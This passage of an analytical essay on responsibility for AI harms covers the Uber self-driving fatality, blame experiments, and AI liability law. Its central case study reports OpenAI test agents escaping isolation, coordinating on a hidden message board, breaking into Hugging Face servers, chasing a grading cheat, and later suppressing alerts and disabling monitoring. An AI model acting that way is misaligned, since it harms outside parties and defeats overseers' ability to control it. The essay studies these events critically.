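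The NTSB formally named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while under the influence of drugs as contributing factors. The agency says it does not assign fault or blame, though its finding can sound like a ranking of blame. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that did not put safety first, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019).

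Only that last link faced criminal charges. An Arizona prosecutor decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber still settled with members of Herzberg's family, and the governor barred it from testing self-driving cars in the state.

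### Driver, car or company?

Under the replacement test, replacing only the car's software would probably have saved Herzberg. A program that stored her path across the road could have started braking seconds earlier. Elish also cites a report that the Volvo's own emergency braking would have been expected to stop the car in time. Replacing only the people would probably have saved her too, since an attentive driver could have braked. So this is another case where each cause appears wholly responsible.

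The test is more useful if we replace the driver and the company separately. With a more attentive driver, Herzberg would probably have lived. But Uber would still have been sending drivers out alone at night, for hours, to watch a machine that rarely required intervention. Sooner or later, one of them would have stopped watching at the wrong moment. Vasquez's lawyer told the judge that it was "not a question of if but when". He was arguing for his client, but the NTSB's findings on complacency support him.

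A more careful company would have reduced that risk on every trip and changed the software. Uber's engineers had chosen the one-second pause, and Uber had decided that the Volvo's brakes would switch off. Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture* quotes Sumwalt calling the failures of both the car and the driver "symptoms of a deeper problem", which was Uber's safety culture. The company had more ways to prevent the death than anyone else, and it had months rather than seconds to act.

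Vasquez fits Elish's idea only partly. Elish wrote before the prosecution but had already noticed how quickly attention moved to the driver. Television stations kept replaying the video of Vasquez looking down and then gasping. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver.

But Elish's concept of a crumple zone applies to people with limited control, and Vasquez had a brake pedal, a steering wheel and one clear duty. The case didn't make the technology look faultless either, because the NTSB published its defects in detail. I think Vasquez deserved some blame but received too large a share of the punishment. Arizona charged Vasquez after the NTSB had published its report, so a thorough investigation does not necessarily protect operators, even though the Therac-25 case might suggest that it does.

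### Experiments on delegation and blame

Do people behave worse when they can hand a decision to a machine, and do others blame them less? Psychologists have tested both questions.

In 2025 the behavioural scientist Nils Köbis and his colleagues reported 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more money if they reported a higher number. When they reported the numbers themselves, about 95% were honest. Others had a program do the reporting. When they had to give it explicit rules, about 75% were honest. When they only had to set its goal on a dial between accuracy and profit, fewer than 20% were, probably because a person who turns a dial towards profit never has to tell anyone to lie. An insurance executive who asks for a model that "reduces unnecessary spending" is in a similar position.

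Köbis and his colleagues also had people give written instructions to large language models and to other people. Participants weren't always more willing to ask a machine to cheat than to ask a person, but the machines were much more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. This supports the earlier worry that replacing an employee with an obedient machine removes someone who might have refused.

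In eight studies from 2022, the psychologist Yochanan Bigman and colleagues asked participants to read about a company whose hiring process discriminated by gender. Participants were less outraged if an algorithm had discriminated than if a person had, and less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. The main reason seemed to be that they didn't think of an algorithm as prejudiced. These results are best read as a record of attitudes at the time, since most of the participants had probably never used a chatbot and attitudes may have changed.

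More recent work by McManus, Mesick and Rutchick (2025) suggests that blame can also shift to the company. They described identical harms involving either a human driver or an autonomous vehicle, and either a human soldier or a robot one. Participants blamed the person less when a machine had taken over the task. The less involved that person was in the harm, the more participants blamed the manufacturer and the technology company's executives. This held whether participants rated each party separately or divided up a fixed total of blame.

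That seems to conflict with the moral crumple zone, but the researchers told participants who had been involved and how, which the public often doesn't know. After a real crash, people see a video of the driver months before they can read about the braking software. The crumple zone may therefore form because people lack the facts they need to share out blame sensibly.

None of these experiments shows how real institutions behave. Lying about a die roll for a small bonus is very different from denying someone nursing care. A manager may worry about her career, regulators and an angry patient's lawyer, or she may face pressure from a sales target, which no experiment included. The participants who read short descriptions also had no power to fine anyone. The studies make it plausible that delegation tempts people to behave badly and that an algorithm can soften public anger, but they don't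 measure how often companies have taken advantage of either.

### Blame as evidence

Killoran and Park argue that when people blame an AI system, their blame contains information about what went wrong. They agree that the system can't be responsible, and that blaming it is therefore a mistake. But they think scholars, who have long treated blame of computers as scapegoating (Nissenbaum's bullet is an example), have been too quick to dismiss it. They divide this blame into three types.

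Killoran and Park call the first type ignorance, as in complaints such as "I don't know how it works". Many such complaints suggest that the system isn't transparent enough and needs to be explained better. The second type is diminished control, as when a nurse says that she couldn't change what the system had decided. This suggests that the organisation has shifted too much authority to the machine and should give some of it back to people. The third is condemnation, when people say that the system put lives at risk or should never have been allowed to do what it did. Here the organisation has broken a shared moral standard, and Killoran and Park think a technical fix won't be enough and the rules for using the system have to change too.

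They also connect the types to the law. Ignorance points to failures of transparency and safeguards, diminished control to an institution that relied too much on automation, and condemnation to wider failures that may involve several kinds of liability.

This is a sensible use of complaints that companies might otherwise throw away. But people complain about what they experienced, which isn't always what caused the harm. Robodebt's victims could fairly have said that they didn't understand how the system worked. Under Killoran and Park's scheme, the remedy for that complaint is a better explanation. But the department could have added a clear paragraph to each letter and gone on demanding money that people didn't owe. The explanation would have helped only by showing someone that the calculation was unlawful.

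The absence of blame is even harder to interpret. Kyle Behm learned that he had been rejected because of a personality test only when a friend told him his score. Applicants without such a friend may not know they have anything to complain about. And if Bigman and colleagues are right that people react less strongly to discrimination by an algorithm than by a person, a regulator who waits for outrage will take longer to act when an algorithm discriminates.

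In a 2024 paper, the philosophers Hannah Altehenger and Leonhard Menges defend blaming AI systems more directly. They argue that blaming an AI system can make sense because it can do much of what blaming a person does. For instance, a patient who says angrily that the insurer's model wronged her tells everyone listening that a standard exists and that she won't accept its violation. Altehenger and Menges conclude that we have some reason to extend our practice of blame to AI systems, though other reasons might outweigh it.

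Killoran and Park treat blame as useful data, which an investigator can use without joining in the blaming. Altehenger and Menges think the blaming itself can be worthwhile. They have to answer the objection, from the Strawsonian debate, that blame must be fitting as well as useful. There is also a practical problem, because a patient who says "the model" wronged her is protesting, but she is also repeating the company's most convenient explanation. She could protest just as strongly against the insurer, which can pay her.

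### Who would read the signal?

Killoran and Park want organisations to treat public blame as information about how they govern their systems, rather than as a public relations problem. That is good advice for an organisation that wants to find its mistakes, but it may not work for one that profits from them.

Suppose an insurer saves $20 million by wrongly refusing 1,000 operations that cost $20,000 each. If 1% of those patients appeal and win, it pays $200,000 for ten operations and still saves $19.8 million. Angry posts about its algorithm cost it nothing unless customers leave or a regulator steps in. Without that pressure, an insurer that cared only about money would use the complaints to reword its refusal letters and would keep refusing the operations.

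Organisations have responded in different ways. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within days of the complaints, but the fix was quick and the flattery was embarrassing. Australian ministers kept defending Robodebt, which was meant to save money. After Herzberg's death, Uber put a second person back in its test cars, monitored drivers' attention as they drove, and kept the Volvo's emergency braking available. The NTSB approved of these changes, which addressed weaknesses that Uber could have found earlier by watching its own recordings.

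So the signal is most likely to work when someone who doesn't profit from the harm can read it. Killoran and Park tell policymakers that recurring patterns of blame point to gaps in regulation, but a policymaker can't see a pattern in complaints that the company keeps to itself. A regulator could require insurers to report every complaint and appeal, along with the tool involved. If one tool stood out, the regulator could have independent doctors re-examine a sample of the refusals that nobody had appealed.

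## A test of both views: OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this, and defenders of the system-first view have warned about this sort of event. But people at OpenAI had designed the test, relaxed the usual safeguards for it and let it continue after several warnings, so the case also fits the people-first view.

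### What happened

Most of the detail comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August. OpenAI wanted to know how well several of its models could hack, so that it could decide what safeguards they needed. It gave them ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task an agent has to find a flaw in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see what the models were capable of. It also tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of what followed.

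The first signs of trouble came in May, during training, when agents that had no permission to communicate began leaving notes for each other on a shared internal service, and some reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both problems late that month. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to agents using this improvised message board to move through the company's network. They decided not to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity overloaded the shared service, and it failed. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and OpenAI resumed its tests. The people leading the repair didn't know about the board or what it meant.

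By 8 July the agents had built another message board and were online again. Some that were stuck on difficult tasks looked for the solutions elsewhere and found a way into Hugging Face. Over roughly two and a half days, agents ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents on the message board at about 1,200. About 700 joined the attack, according to a legal complaint described in International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

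Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it told law enforcement and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI began to investigate only on 19 July, after an alert about activity in its own network. The next day its staff linked that activity to the Hugging Face intrusion, and on 21 July OpenAI said publicly that the agents were its own.

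Much of the attack didn't even help the agents cheat. Greenblatt reports that the agents had a cheat for the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. OpenAI explains that some agents had read in a public description of ExploitGym that the scoring program also checks how an agent found each answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so breaking into Hugging Face didn't raise the agents' scores.

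After the intrusion, OpenAI restricted access to the research model, delayed some of its training runs and isolated its test environments more strictly. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests them with tools. It also clarified its rules on who can stop a run, and is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

### Did the agents carry out their instructions?

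On 25 September Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said he would resist describing AI agents as autonomous actors that "break loose". In his view, if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* reports his further claim that companies have sometimes described systems as beyond human control, but audit trails then showed that the systems were carrying out instructions. He was talking about recent incidents in general. To test his claim on the Hugging Face intrusion, we have to separate the goal OpenAI assigned, the means the agents used and the limits OpenAI set.

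OpenAI gave the agents the goal of obtaining hidden answers by hacking, so it had reason to expect that they would hack something. OpenAI thinks its training may also have accidentally encouraged cheating, because some agents got high scores through methods that nobody intended, such as copying a program they were supposed to recreate.

But nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face as a means to their goal. One agent noted in its written reasoning that its instructions covered the assigned target, "not external HF". It paused, then continued on an instruction from another agent, which had posted "GO" on the message board. Other agents with the same kind of assignment read the board, described the activity as unethical and didn't join in, so OpenAI's instructions don't seem enough to explain the break-in.

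The agents also went past OpenAI's limits on internet access and communication. The law professor Gabriel Weil adds in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that the company's written specification for its models forbids conduct like this. So Ferguson is right about the goal but wrong about the means and the limits. Similarly, if a restaurant owner tells the cook to put lamb on Friday's menu and the cook steals a sheep, the cook is pursuing the owner's goal, but the owner didn't tell him to steal.

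Ferguson wants developers to answer for what their agents do, but his description could make that harder. If a developer is responsible because it gave the instructions, OpenAI can truthfully reply that it never gave this one. Weil gives a better argument for holding developers responsible. He says that under ordinary legal rules, a nightclub is liable for a bouncer who breaks a customer's arm while working the door too roughly, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Weil thinks the agents were like the rough bouncer, because they were still pursuing the score that OpenAI had set. The comparison fits less well for the agents that stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting access and passwords for the group. The law also doesn't yet treat software as an employee, and Weil would prefer a strict liability rule.

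### The argument over the word "rogue"

Many reports called the agents "rogue". Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, objects that the word implies an independent decision to do something prohibited, and that it lets companies avoid responsibility. He says that OpenAI's agents did unexpected things, but that the company doesn't appear to have restricted them from hacking. Higgins was mainly discussing later reports about agents that got into government databases while doing research tasks. He may be right about some of those, but he would be wrong about Hugging Face, where the agents had to defeat OpenAI's controls before they could reach the internet.

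Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026) compares the agents to a child who got onto a hotel's wi-fi because they had learned on an earlier holiday that the password was just a surname and a room number. No one would say that the child had escaped containment. The column also cites advice from the Associated Press that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". The wi-fi story doesn't suit an argument against treating machines as human, since a child does want to play games. But the column is right that a system can achieve a lot through persistence and pattern recognition, without malice. A Hugging Face employee who helped to reconstruct the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. People who imagine a machine rebellion will look for hatred or ambition, and may not consider that a scoring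 rule could be the cause.

Instead of using the word, we can say that the agents entered systems they had no authority to enter. This implies nothing about their desires and reminds us that somebody had set the limits. What the agents did is still alarming, because they found flaws that nobody knew about and divided the work among themselves, though OpenAI had meant them to work separately. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the chief executive of Hugging Face called the intrusion the first instance he knew of "something quite autonomous" doing such a thing.

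No one can fully explain why the agents behaved this way. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, helped investigate the incident. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough inquiry would require rerunning the models in similar situations, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff. Ideally, researchers would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed.

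OpenAI refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed", which is true but could distract from the people who let the test continue. By Rubel and colleagues' definition, this would be agency laundering only if OpenAI also failed to account for its own part. In its August account, the company admits to missed warnings and missing monitors, so it did account for a good deal. Talk of autonomous machines doesn't seem to have deterred lawyers. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, quotes a former FTC official who told an audience in Washington that "the lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company".

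### What we can judge without understanding the model

Outsiders can assess several of OpenAI's choices without knowing how the model works internally, including the design of the test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (about 22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Such a test needs hard tasks, because a test that every model passes can't measure a stronger one. But the agents rarely gave up, and those that caused most of the trouble had put enormous effort into their tasks. OpenAI could have limited that effort or given credit for stopping.

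OpenAI's isolation of the agents also depended on software with undiscovered flaws. The company couldn't have repaired those flaws in advance, but it could have assumed that some existed, since it was testing whether its models could find such flaws.

The lack of monitoring is harder to excuse. Weil thinks it isn't clear that relaxing the models' safeguards was unreasonable, given the benefits of testing a less restricted model. But a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person doesn't have to make the agent any worse at hacking, so the purpose of the test didn't require OpenAI to do without one. The company already used such monitors on many of its training runs. It says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. (This is a claim about the system OpenAI had in August, after it had studied the incident.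 The one it had in July might have done worse.)

OpenAI also responded slowly. Staff had reason to look harder in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but the company raised its own alarm three days after Hugging Face announced the attack. The delay was partly a problem of many hands, because one team saw the message board in May and other people led the repair in July, but the company could have solved that problem with a rule about whom to tell.

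OpenAI disclosed its involvement quickly once it knew, and let outsiders examine what had happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The company could redact their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. This is better than a company investigating itself alone, but it falls well short of the NTSB's inquiry into Uber.

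### Could OpenAI have foreseen it?

On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in California. The group alleges that employees or officers caused the unauthorised access knowingly or in "willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

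California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and he blames a culture that he alleges put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

Being able to foresee this kind of harm is probably enough for culpability, even though nobody could have predicted that the agents would attack Hugging Face in particular. By early July, people at OpenAI knew that agents had got past their restrictions, reached the internet and moved through the company's network. An intrusion into someone else's network was a foreseeable next step by then, though it would have been much less obvious in early May.

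That supports a charge of carelessness against the company. Wilful blindness is a more serious charge, because it requires that someone suspected the truth and avoided finding out. The public evidence fits confusion between teams at least as well as it fits wilful blindness, though emails and testimony could change that.

California also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times but had publicly reported only 27 cases, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The larger number doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. The Singapore Consensus counts an incident as a loss of control only if there is no clear path to regaining control, so the Hugging Face intrusion wouldn't qualify. The gap between 80 and 27 may matter more for accountability, because the public can't ask about incidents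 it hasn't heard of. Part of the gap could be delay, since OpenAI was still reviewing old tests in October.

### The Medicare portal

The clearest human failing came after a much smaller breach. On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got into a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and obtained non-public statistics. OpenAI says the model was looking for answers during an evaluation and saw no personal health records.

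The company discovered this in August, while reviewing old tests after the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on 10 September, in an email to a public address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). It therefore waited between ten days and almost six weeks, whereas it had contacted Hugging Face within about a day of making the connection. One difference is that Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack publicly, while the Australian agency didn't know there was anything to ask about.

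OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company's response was "not good enough". He gave two reasons for the delay. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports one, that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports the other, that staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

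The agency needed to know about the breach so that it could check its own records and close the hole, though wanting more facts first is understandable. Notifying the agency didn't require understanding how a neural network works. The people who waited knew about the breach and controlled the delay, so they can't use the usual excuses of ignorance or lack of control. Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI hadn't reported it.

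The delay was also easy to fix. Kwon said OpenAI would now notify people even when it had only partial information, and it told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. By October it had contacted more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Kwon said the company would welcome a legal duty to report such incidents, which Australia was considering.

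### What the other companies' incidents add

Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government websites, which is reassuring for Australia but doesn't make the incidents elsewhere less serious.

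If OpenAI were the only company to report such a case, we might blame bad management there. Cases at several companies suggest a shared cause, but it could be the technology, the incentives or both, since the companies all train large models by rewarding success and all compete to release stronger ones. The recurrence is also a poor defence for OpenAI, because a known problem across the industry is a reason for each company to take more care.

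### Replacing the model or the people

The replacement test works better here than in most cases because OpenAI did something close to half of it, keeping the model the same and changing only the conditions that people had chosen for it. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get.

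That strongly supports the people-first view, but OpenAI did the measuring itself, and a large reduction may not be enough when there are many agents. If the number of agents that joined the attack had fallen by a factor of 100, it would have been about seven instead of 700. But the agents shared their discoveries, so one that found a way in could have shown it to the others.

More careful managers would also have monitored the test and probably stopped it in late June. The Hugging Face intrusion would then most likely not have happened, even with the same model. The agents might still have surprised OpenAI inside its own network in May.

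Replacing only the model could also have prevented the intrusion, either with a weaker one that couldn't get out or with one that reliably respected its limits. Some agents declined to join the attack, so respecting limits was possible, but OpenAI didn't know how to make agents do so every time, and its training had sometimes rewarded the opposite. Better monitoring was available in July but a reliably obedient model wasn't, so the people were the better place to intervene, even though either change would have been enough.

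This might not stay true. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. According to California's complaint, an agent escaped its test environment during a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, much faster than in July, but the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. In August the company had said that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this was one of those alerts, staff broke a rule the company had set the month before.

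Monitoring also works only while the agents don't interfere with it. California says in its complaint that OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If agents get better at this, careful managers will need either monitors that the agents can't tamper with or models that don't try to.

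## How the law holds people and companies to account

Courts already have to decide who pays when an AI system harms someone, often without anyone being able to explain what the system did. Bengio and colleagues think it is uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and several companies may share responsibility for them. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, observe that the black-box problem has put some legal scholars off the subject altogether. But a claimant does not always need to show how the system works internally, depending on what she has to prove.

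### Four ways to sue over a wrong dose

Suppose a chain of clinics lets patients ask a chatbot about their medicines. The clinics built it on a language model that they rent from a developer. Margaret has arthritis and takes 10 mg of methotrexate once a week. She asks the chatbot how often to take it, and it replies "once a day". After a week she has taken 70 mg instead of 10, and she is in hospital with damaged bone marrow. (People were taking methotrexate daily by mistake long before chatbots existed, and some of them died, so doctors know this error well.)

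Her most obvious claim is negligence, for which she must show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her a foreseeable injury. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested, as a rough test, that reasonable care requires a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

Suppose the clinics could have spent $50,000 a year to make the chatbot copy doses from each patient's prescription. Without this precaution, the chatbot seriously injures one patient in 100,000 each year. The clinics have 200,000 patients and each injury costs $400,000, so the expected loss is $800,000 a year. The clinics were careless not to take the precaution, because it would have cost less than the expected loss.

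Margaret can argue this without knowing why the model wrote "day" instead of "week". Her claim against the developer is harder to prove if she says it trained the model badly. She has to show what the developer should have done differently, and that the chatbot would then have given her the right answer. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, points out that showing this takes at least the expertise and money to audit a model from outside, and ideally access to the company's systems. So opacity is a bigger obstacle to proving carelessness in training than to proving carelessness in deployment.

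She could also claim that the chatbot was a defective product. In much of the United States, a plaintiff who challenges a product's design has to show that a safer design was reasonably available, which may again require technical evidence. Sometimes a competitor's product provides that evidence. Hilbert cites a child-safety benchmark on which scores for emotional grooming and manipulation ranged from 0% for Grok 4 to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. A court could conclude from these scores that a safer chatbot was possible, even if it didn't understand any of the models. But the maker of a low-scoring model could argue that the test doesn't resemble real use.

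Courts dealt with product failures nobody could explain long before AI. In 1944 the California Supreme Court heard the case of Gladys Escola, a waitress whose hand was badly cut when a Coca-Cola bottle exploded in it. She couldn't show what had been wrong with the bottle, but the court let the jury infer that the company had been careless, because bottles don't usually explode if the people who fill them take care. Product liability law now has a similar doctrine for malfunctions, and Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes applying it to negligence claims about large AI models. It would work best for dramatic failures, since a chatbot that gets one drug dose in 100,000 wrong may be as good as careful people could make it.

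Employers can also be liable for their employees' carelessness. If a nurse had carelessly told Margaret to take her tablets every day, the clinics would have to pay even if they had chosen and trained the nurse well. With the chatbot, no employee was careless, unless, say, a pharmacist was supposed to check its answers and didn't.

Some lawyers want to extend this rule to software. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a court let a case continue on the theory that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, acted as an agent of the employers who used it. Hilbert overstates the ruling by writing that the court held a company liable for AI that acted as its agent. If courts do extend the rule, they will have to decide which acts belong to a system's job, as Weil did when he compared OpenAI's agents to a rough bouncer. A transcript of what the system did will usually help them decide this more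 than an account of its inner workings.

Under strict liability, Margaret wouldn't have to show that anyone was careless. DT Next's *Product liability* gives the example of a tiger that bites a neighbour. The owner has to pay, however carefully she guarded it. American law treats a few unusually dangerous activities, such as storing toxic chemicals, the same way.

Opacity matters much less here, but the claimant still has to prove what caused the harm. That is easy for Margaret, because she has the chatbot's message and the hospital's blood tests. It can be very hard when the harm is psychological. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, which Hilbert calculates is 630,000 people out of 900 million. After publishing that figure, OpenAI can hardly say it didn't expect such people to use ChatGPT. But some of them would have been ill anyway, so the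 figure doesn't show whether the chatbot made a particular person worse. Even a perfect explanation of the model might not settle that, because the court also needs to know what would have happened to the person without the chatbot.

### The excuse that the chatbot acted alone

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about flying to his grandmother's funeral. It told him that he could pay the full fare and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because he had not requested it before the flight. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02, including fees, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) recounts.

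The case is famous for an argument that Air Canada may not have made in so many words. The tribunal wrote that the airline "in effect" suggested its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was simply part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. The airline lost because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Nobody needed to find out why the model had invented the policy. (The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and the sum was small.)

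California has written a similar principle into law. Under *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316, 2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". According to Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*, the law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers everyone from the developer of the original model to the business that uses it, even if that business knows little about how the model works.

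Margaret's clinics could still argue that the chatbot's answer didn't cause her illness, that nobody could have foreseen the mistake, or that someone else was partly at fault, and she would have to prove her case.

Industry groups opposed the bill. Chamber of Progress complained that it restricted what defendants could argue before anyone had settled when claimants could sue, and predicted that a flood of lawsuits would discourage investment. TechNet feared that companies would face strict liability for any harm allegedly associated with AI. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also warned that courts might exclude all evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or another party's fault.

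The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) replies that the bill doesn't change the basis for liability, which seems right. But the warning about evidence was reasonable, because the version the committees reviewed didn't list any defences that defendants could keep. The final law does list them, including causation, foreseeability and comparative fault.

The committee also said that the defence didn't appear to have been used in California and probably wouldn't have succeeded. It expected the bill to matter more once AI systems do things that their owners don't want and that nobody can trace to a design choice. Even then, a defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The clinics can't tell a jury that the chatbot acted on its own, but they can say that no reasonable clinic would have expected its answer. That argument would probably fail against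 Margaret, because her kind of overdose is so well known. A careful developer who had unexpectedly encountered emergent misalignment in 2024 would have a much better chance. AB 316 therefore leaves in place a defence that is sometimes good, but a skilled lawyer may be able to use it to reintroduce the bad one that the bill removes.

### The European Union's rules on evidence

Even with AB 316, Margaret has a practical problem because the companies hold most of the evidence. If she lived in Europe, the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) might help. It updates the EU's 1985 rules on defective products and expressly covers software and AI systems. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that a claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was at fault.

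Under Article 9, if a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order has to be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. Margaret could present the chatbot's message and her medical records, then ask for the test results on dosing questions.

Article 10 sets out when courts presume what the claimant would otherwise have to prove. The court presumes that a product was defective if the company doesn't disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the product's technical complexity makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that it is likely for the court to presume it. According to the directive's preamble,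 she doesn't have to explain how the AI system's characteristics make her case hard to prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

These rules address two of Burrell's kinds of opacity separately. Disclosure helps when the company is concealing something, and the presumption for complex products helps when the company has handed over everything and still nobody can say why the model gave a particular answer. Eric Loomis, who couldn't examine the formula behind his COMPAS scores, had no such help, though this directive wouldn't have covered his criminal case.

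The directive also has large gaps. A maker can escape liability by showing that, given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time, nobody could have discovered the defect while the product was under its control. So liability without fault still may not reach the surprise that careful people had no reason to expect, which is the case that worries philosophers most. (Companies can't use the fact that a defect arose after the sale as an excuse if it came from their own software update.)

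Only natural persons can claim under the directive, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), so a company in Hugging Face's position couldn't. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to personal property or data. Discrimination or financial loss isn't enough by itself, so the directive wouldn't help a job applicant like Kyle Behm either.

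The new rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and EU countries must write them into national law by then. Germany published its act on 27 October. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), the act also lets courts order disclosure from suppliers and regulators who aren't parties to the lawsuit, but courts don't presume a defect if those third parties refuse. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Spain was still at an early stage in late October. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland's government expected to meet the deadline but had not published a draft law.

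The 1985 rules still cover older products, so both sets of rules will be in force for about ten years. If the clinics' chatbot reached the market in November 2026 and harms someone in 2028, the old rules probably apply, unless somebody has substantially changed it before then. The directive doesn't bind Britain, but Britain's Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on whether to treat software as a product too.

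The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules after recent incidents with AI agents, some of which happened in testing. Incidents in testing expose a gap in the law, because a company that is still testing a model may not have put a product on the market. Members of the European Parliament disagree about bringing the proposal back. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member who said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

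### Dividing the bill

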